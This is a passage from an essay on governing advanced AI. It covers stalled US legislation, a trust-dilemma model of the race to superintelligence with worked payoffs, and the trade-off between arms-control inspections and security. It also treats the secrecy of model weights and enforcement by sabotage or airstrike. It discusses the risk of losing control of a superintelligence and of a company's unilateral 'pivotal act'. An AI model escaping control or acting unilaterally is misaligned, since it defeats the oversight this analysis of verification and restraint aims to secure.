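Whether Congress will pass such rules is uncertain. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that American AI legislation has largely stalled. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans want safety rules even if they slow development, and that a bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs. But overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which Wiblin expects to be hard without weakening the bill. For now this supports Wentworth, since an alarming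 breach and strong public concern have not yet produced a binding limit. It doesn't support his estimate that acting alone is a hundred times as likely to succeed, because nobody has shown that a pivotal act would work.

### When would rivals hold back?

American legislation would not stop a project in China, so pursuing the same end openly also requires an international agreement. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that such an agreement is more realistic than it looks. They start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race to superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals have reason to attack the project building it, losing control of it would be catastrophic, and the few people in charge could overpower their own democracy.

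In a prisoner's dilemma, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. Katzke and Futerman think the dangers turn the race into a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. With their illustrative numbers, a country's payoffs are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Country races | 2 | 1 |

(Read in the usual order, the paper's own table swaps the 0 and the 2, which would contradict its argument.)

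If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better when 10p is greater than 1 + p, so p must be above 1/9, or about 11%. Inspections could therefore be far from perfect and still give each country enough confidence. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, each country would need to be more than 50% sure that the other would hold back.

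The result depends on the 2 in the bottom row. A government that expected to win the race and keep control of its AI might put that number at 12, and it would then race whatever its rival did. The case for an agreement is strongest if leaders believe winning would be dangerous for the winner.

In another of the paper's examples, the United States thinks it would have a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it built. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control of its own. A government that cares only about survival would build the AI. But an agreement that cut the Chinese risk to 5% would make holding back safer, even without eliminating that risk.

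### The transparency-security trade-off

Countries that want an agreement may still refuse the inspections it needs. Katzke and Futerman draw on *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), in which the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspections must reveal enough to show that a country is complying, but not so much that they threaten its security. An inspector checking for a forbidden weapon may learn about permitted ones, or discover where a bomb would do the most damage.

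In the earlier model, a rival attacks if q × s × L is greater than C. Inspection can lower q, the rival's belief that there is a decisive plan, but what inspectors incidentally learn about the site can also raise s, the chance that an attack would succeed. Suppose L is 100, C is 10, and a well-hidden project has a q of 0.3 and an s of 0.2. The product is 6, so the rival does not attack. If an inspection halves q to 0.15 but reveals enough about the site to raise s to 0.8, the product becomes 12 and the rival attacks. If s rises only to 0.5, the product is 7.5 and the rival still does not attack.

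The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 with no system for checking compliance, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, partly because it might expose defence work and companies' trade secrets. Nuclear negotiators had more success with narrower inspections. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid the warheads' design.

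Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, explain that AI is harder to inspect than nuclear technology because its military and civilian uses are harder to tell apart and because it may soon be part of almost every weapon and industry. The software that plans deliveries, for example, can also plan military supplies. Nuclear work takes place at a limited number of special sites, so an inspector at a power plant learns little about the country's army. To check how a country uses a general AI model, inspectors might need its algorithms, its training data and its plans for using the model. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of overlapping uses and widespread adoption a "dead zone" for arms control, and they consider the idea of an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency fundamentally flawed.

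One proposal is an "AI cartel", a term Sacks used as an accusation. Leading states and companies would agree to keep military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example by running it on separate hardware or adding marks that inspectors could verify. Rockets are a precedent. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways, but by the 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos while space rockets still stood above ground. Companies might join the cartel to win government contracts or avoid losing markets. The agreement would help governments monitor each other's armies, but it would not help them monitor a company planning a pivotal act with an ordinary commercial model.

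Katzke and Futerman accept that controlling AI in general would probably fail, but they think a superintelligence project would be easier to inspect. It would need the largest data centres, which other countries can see from satellites, and the economy would not yet depend on its product. A government could also keep its training computers separate from those running military AI, so that inspectors saw only the training computers. They concede that inspection gets harder if developers can spread training across many sites or need much less computing power.

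They are probably right about the largest training runs, and Vaynman and Volpe about most of what happens afterwards. Amodei's waiting period is a good example. A satellite can't show whether a company is using its new model to test safeguards or to design the next model, since both may run on the same computers. An inspector would need the company's internal records, which also contain the secrets competitors want most. Zero-knowledge methods might eventually reduce what the inspector has to see, but until then somebody has to trust people inside the building.

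### What would still be secret?

An open project would still need to keep some secrets. The most important are the weights of advanced models, since limits on a model's developer would not bind someone who stole it. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights, which would give it fuller access to American models than the US government has. Amodei's proposals include protecting weights and confidential algorithms, along with stronger measures against distillation. Yudkowsky's 2017 demand for strong security therefore applies equally to a public project.

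Companies would also keep secret the details of their defences, such as how they detect intruders and which weaknesses they haven't yet fixed. Evaluators could report that a model gives useful help with biological weapons without publishing its answers. The dates of surprise inspections would have to stay secret from the companies.

Enforcement might need secrecy too. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, Yudkowsky wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike to uphold an international moratorium. They would want to conceal the timing of the attack, as police do before a raid, but the data centre's owners would know the rule and could avoid the attack by complying. In the standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by contrast, each state decides for itself when to sabotage another's project. Katzke and Futerman doubt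 that enforcement strikes would often be necessary, because they think fear of the race would keep most countries in the agreement.
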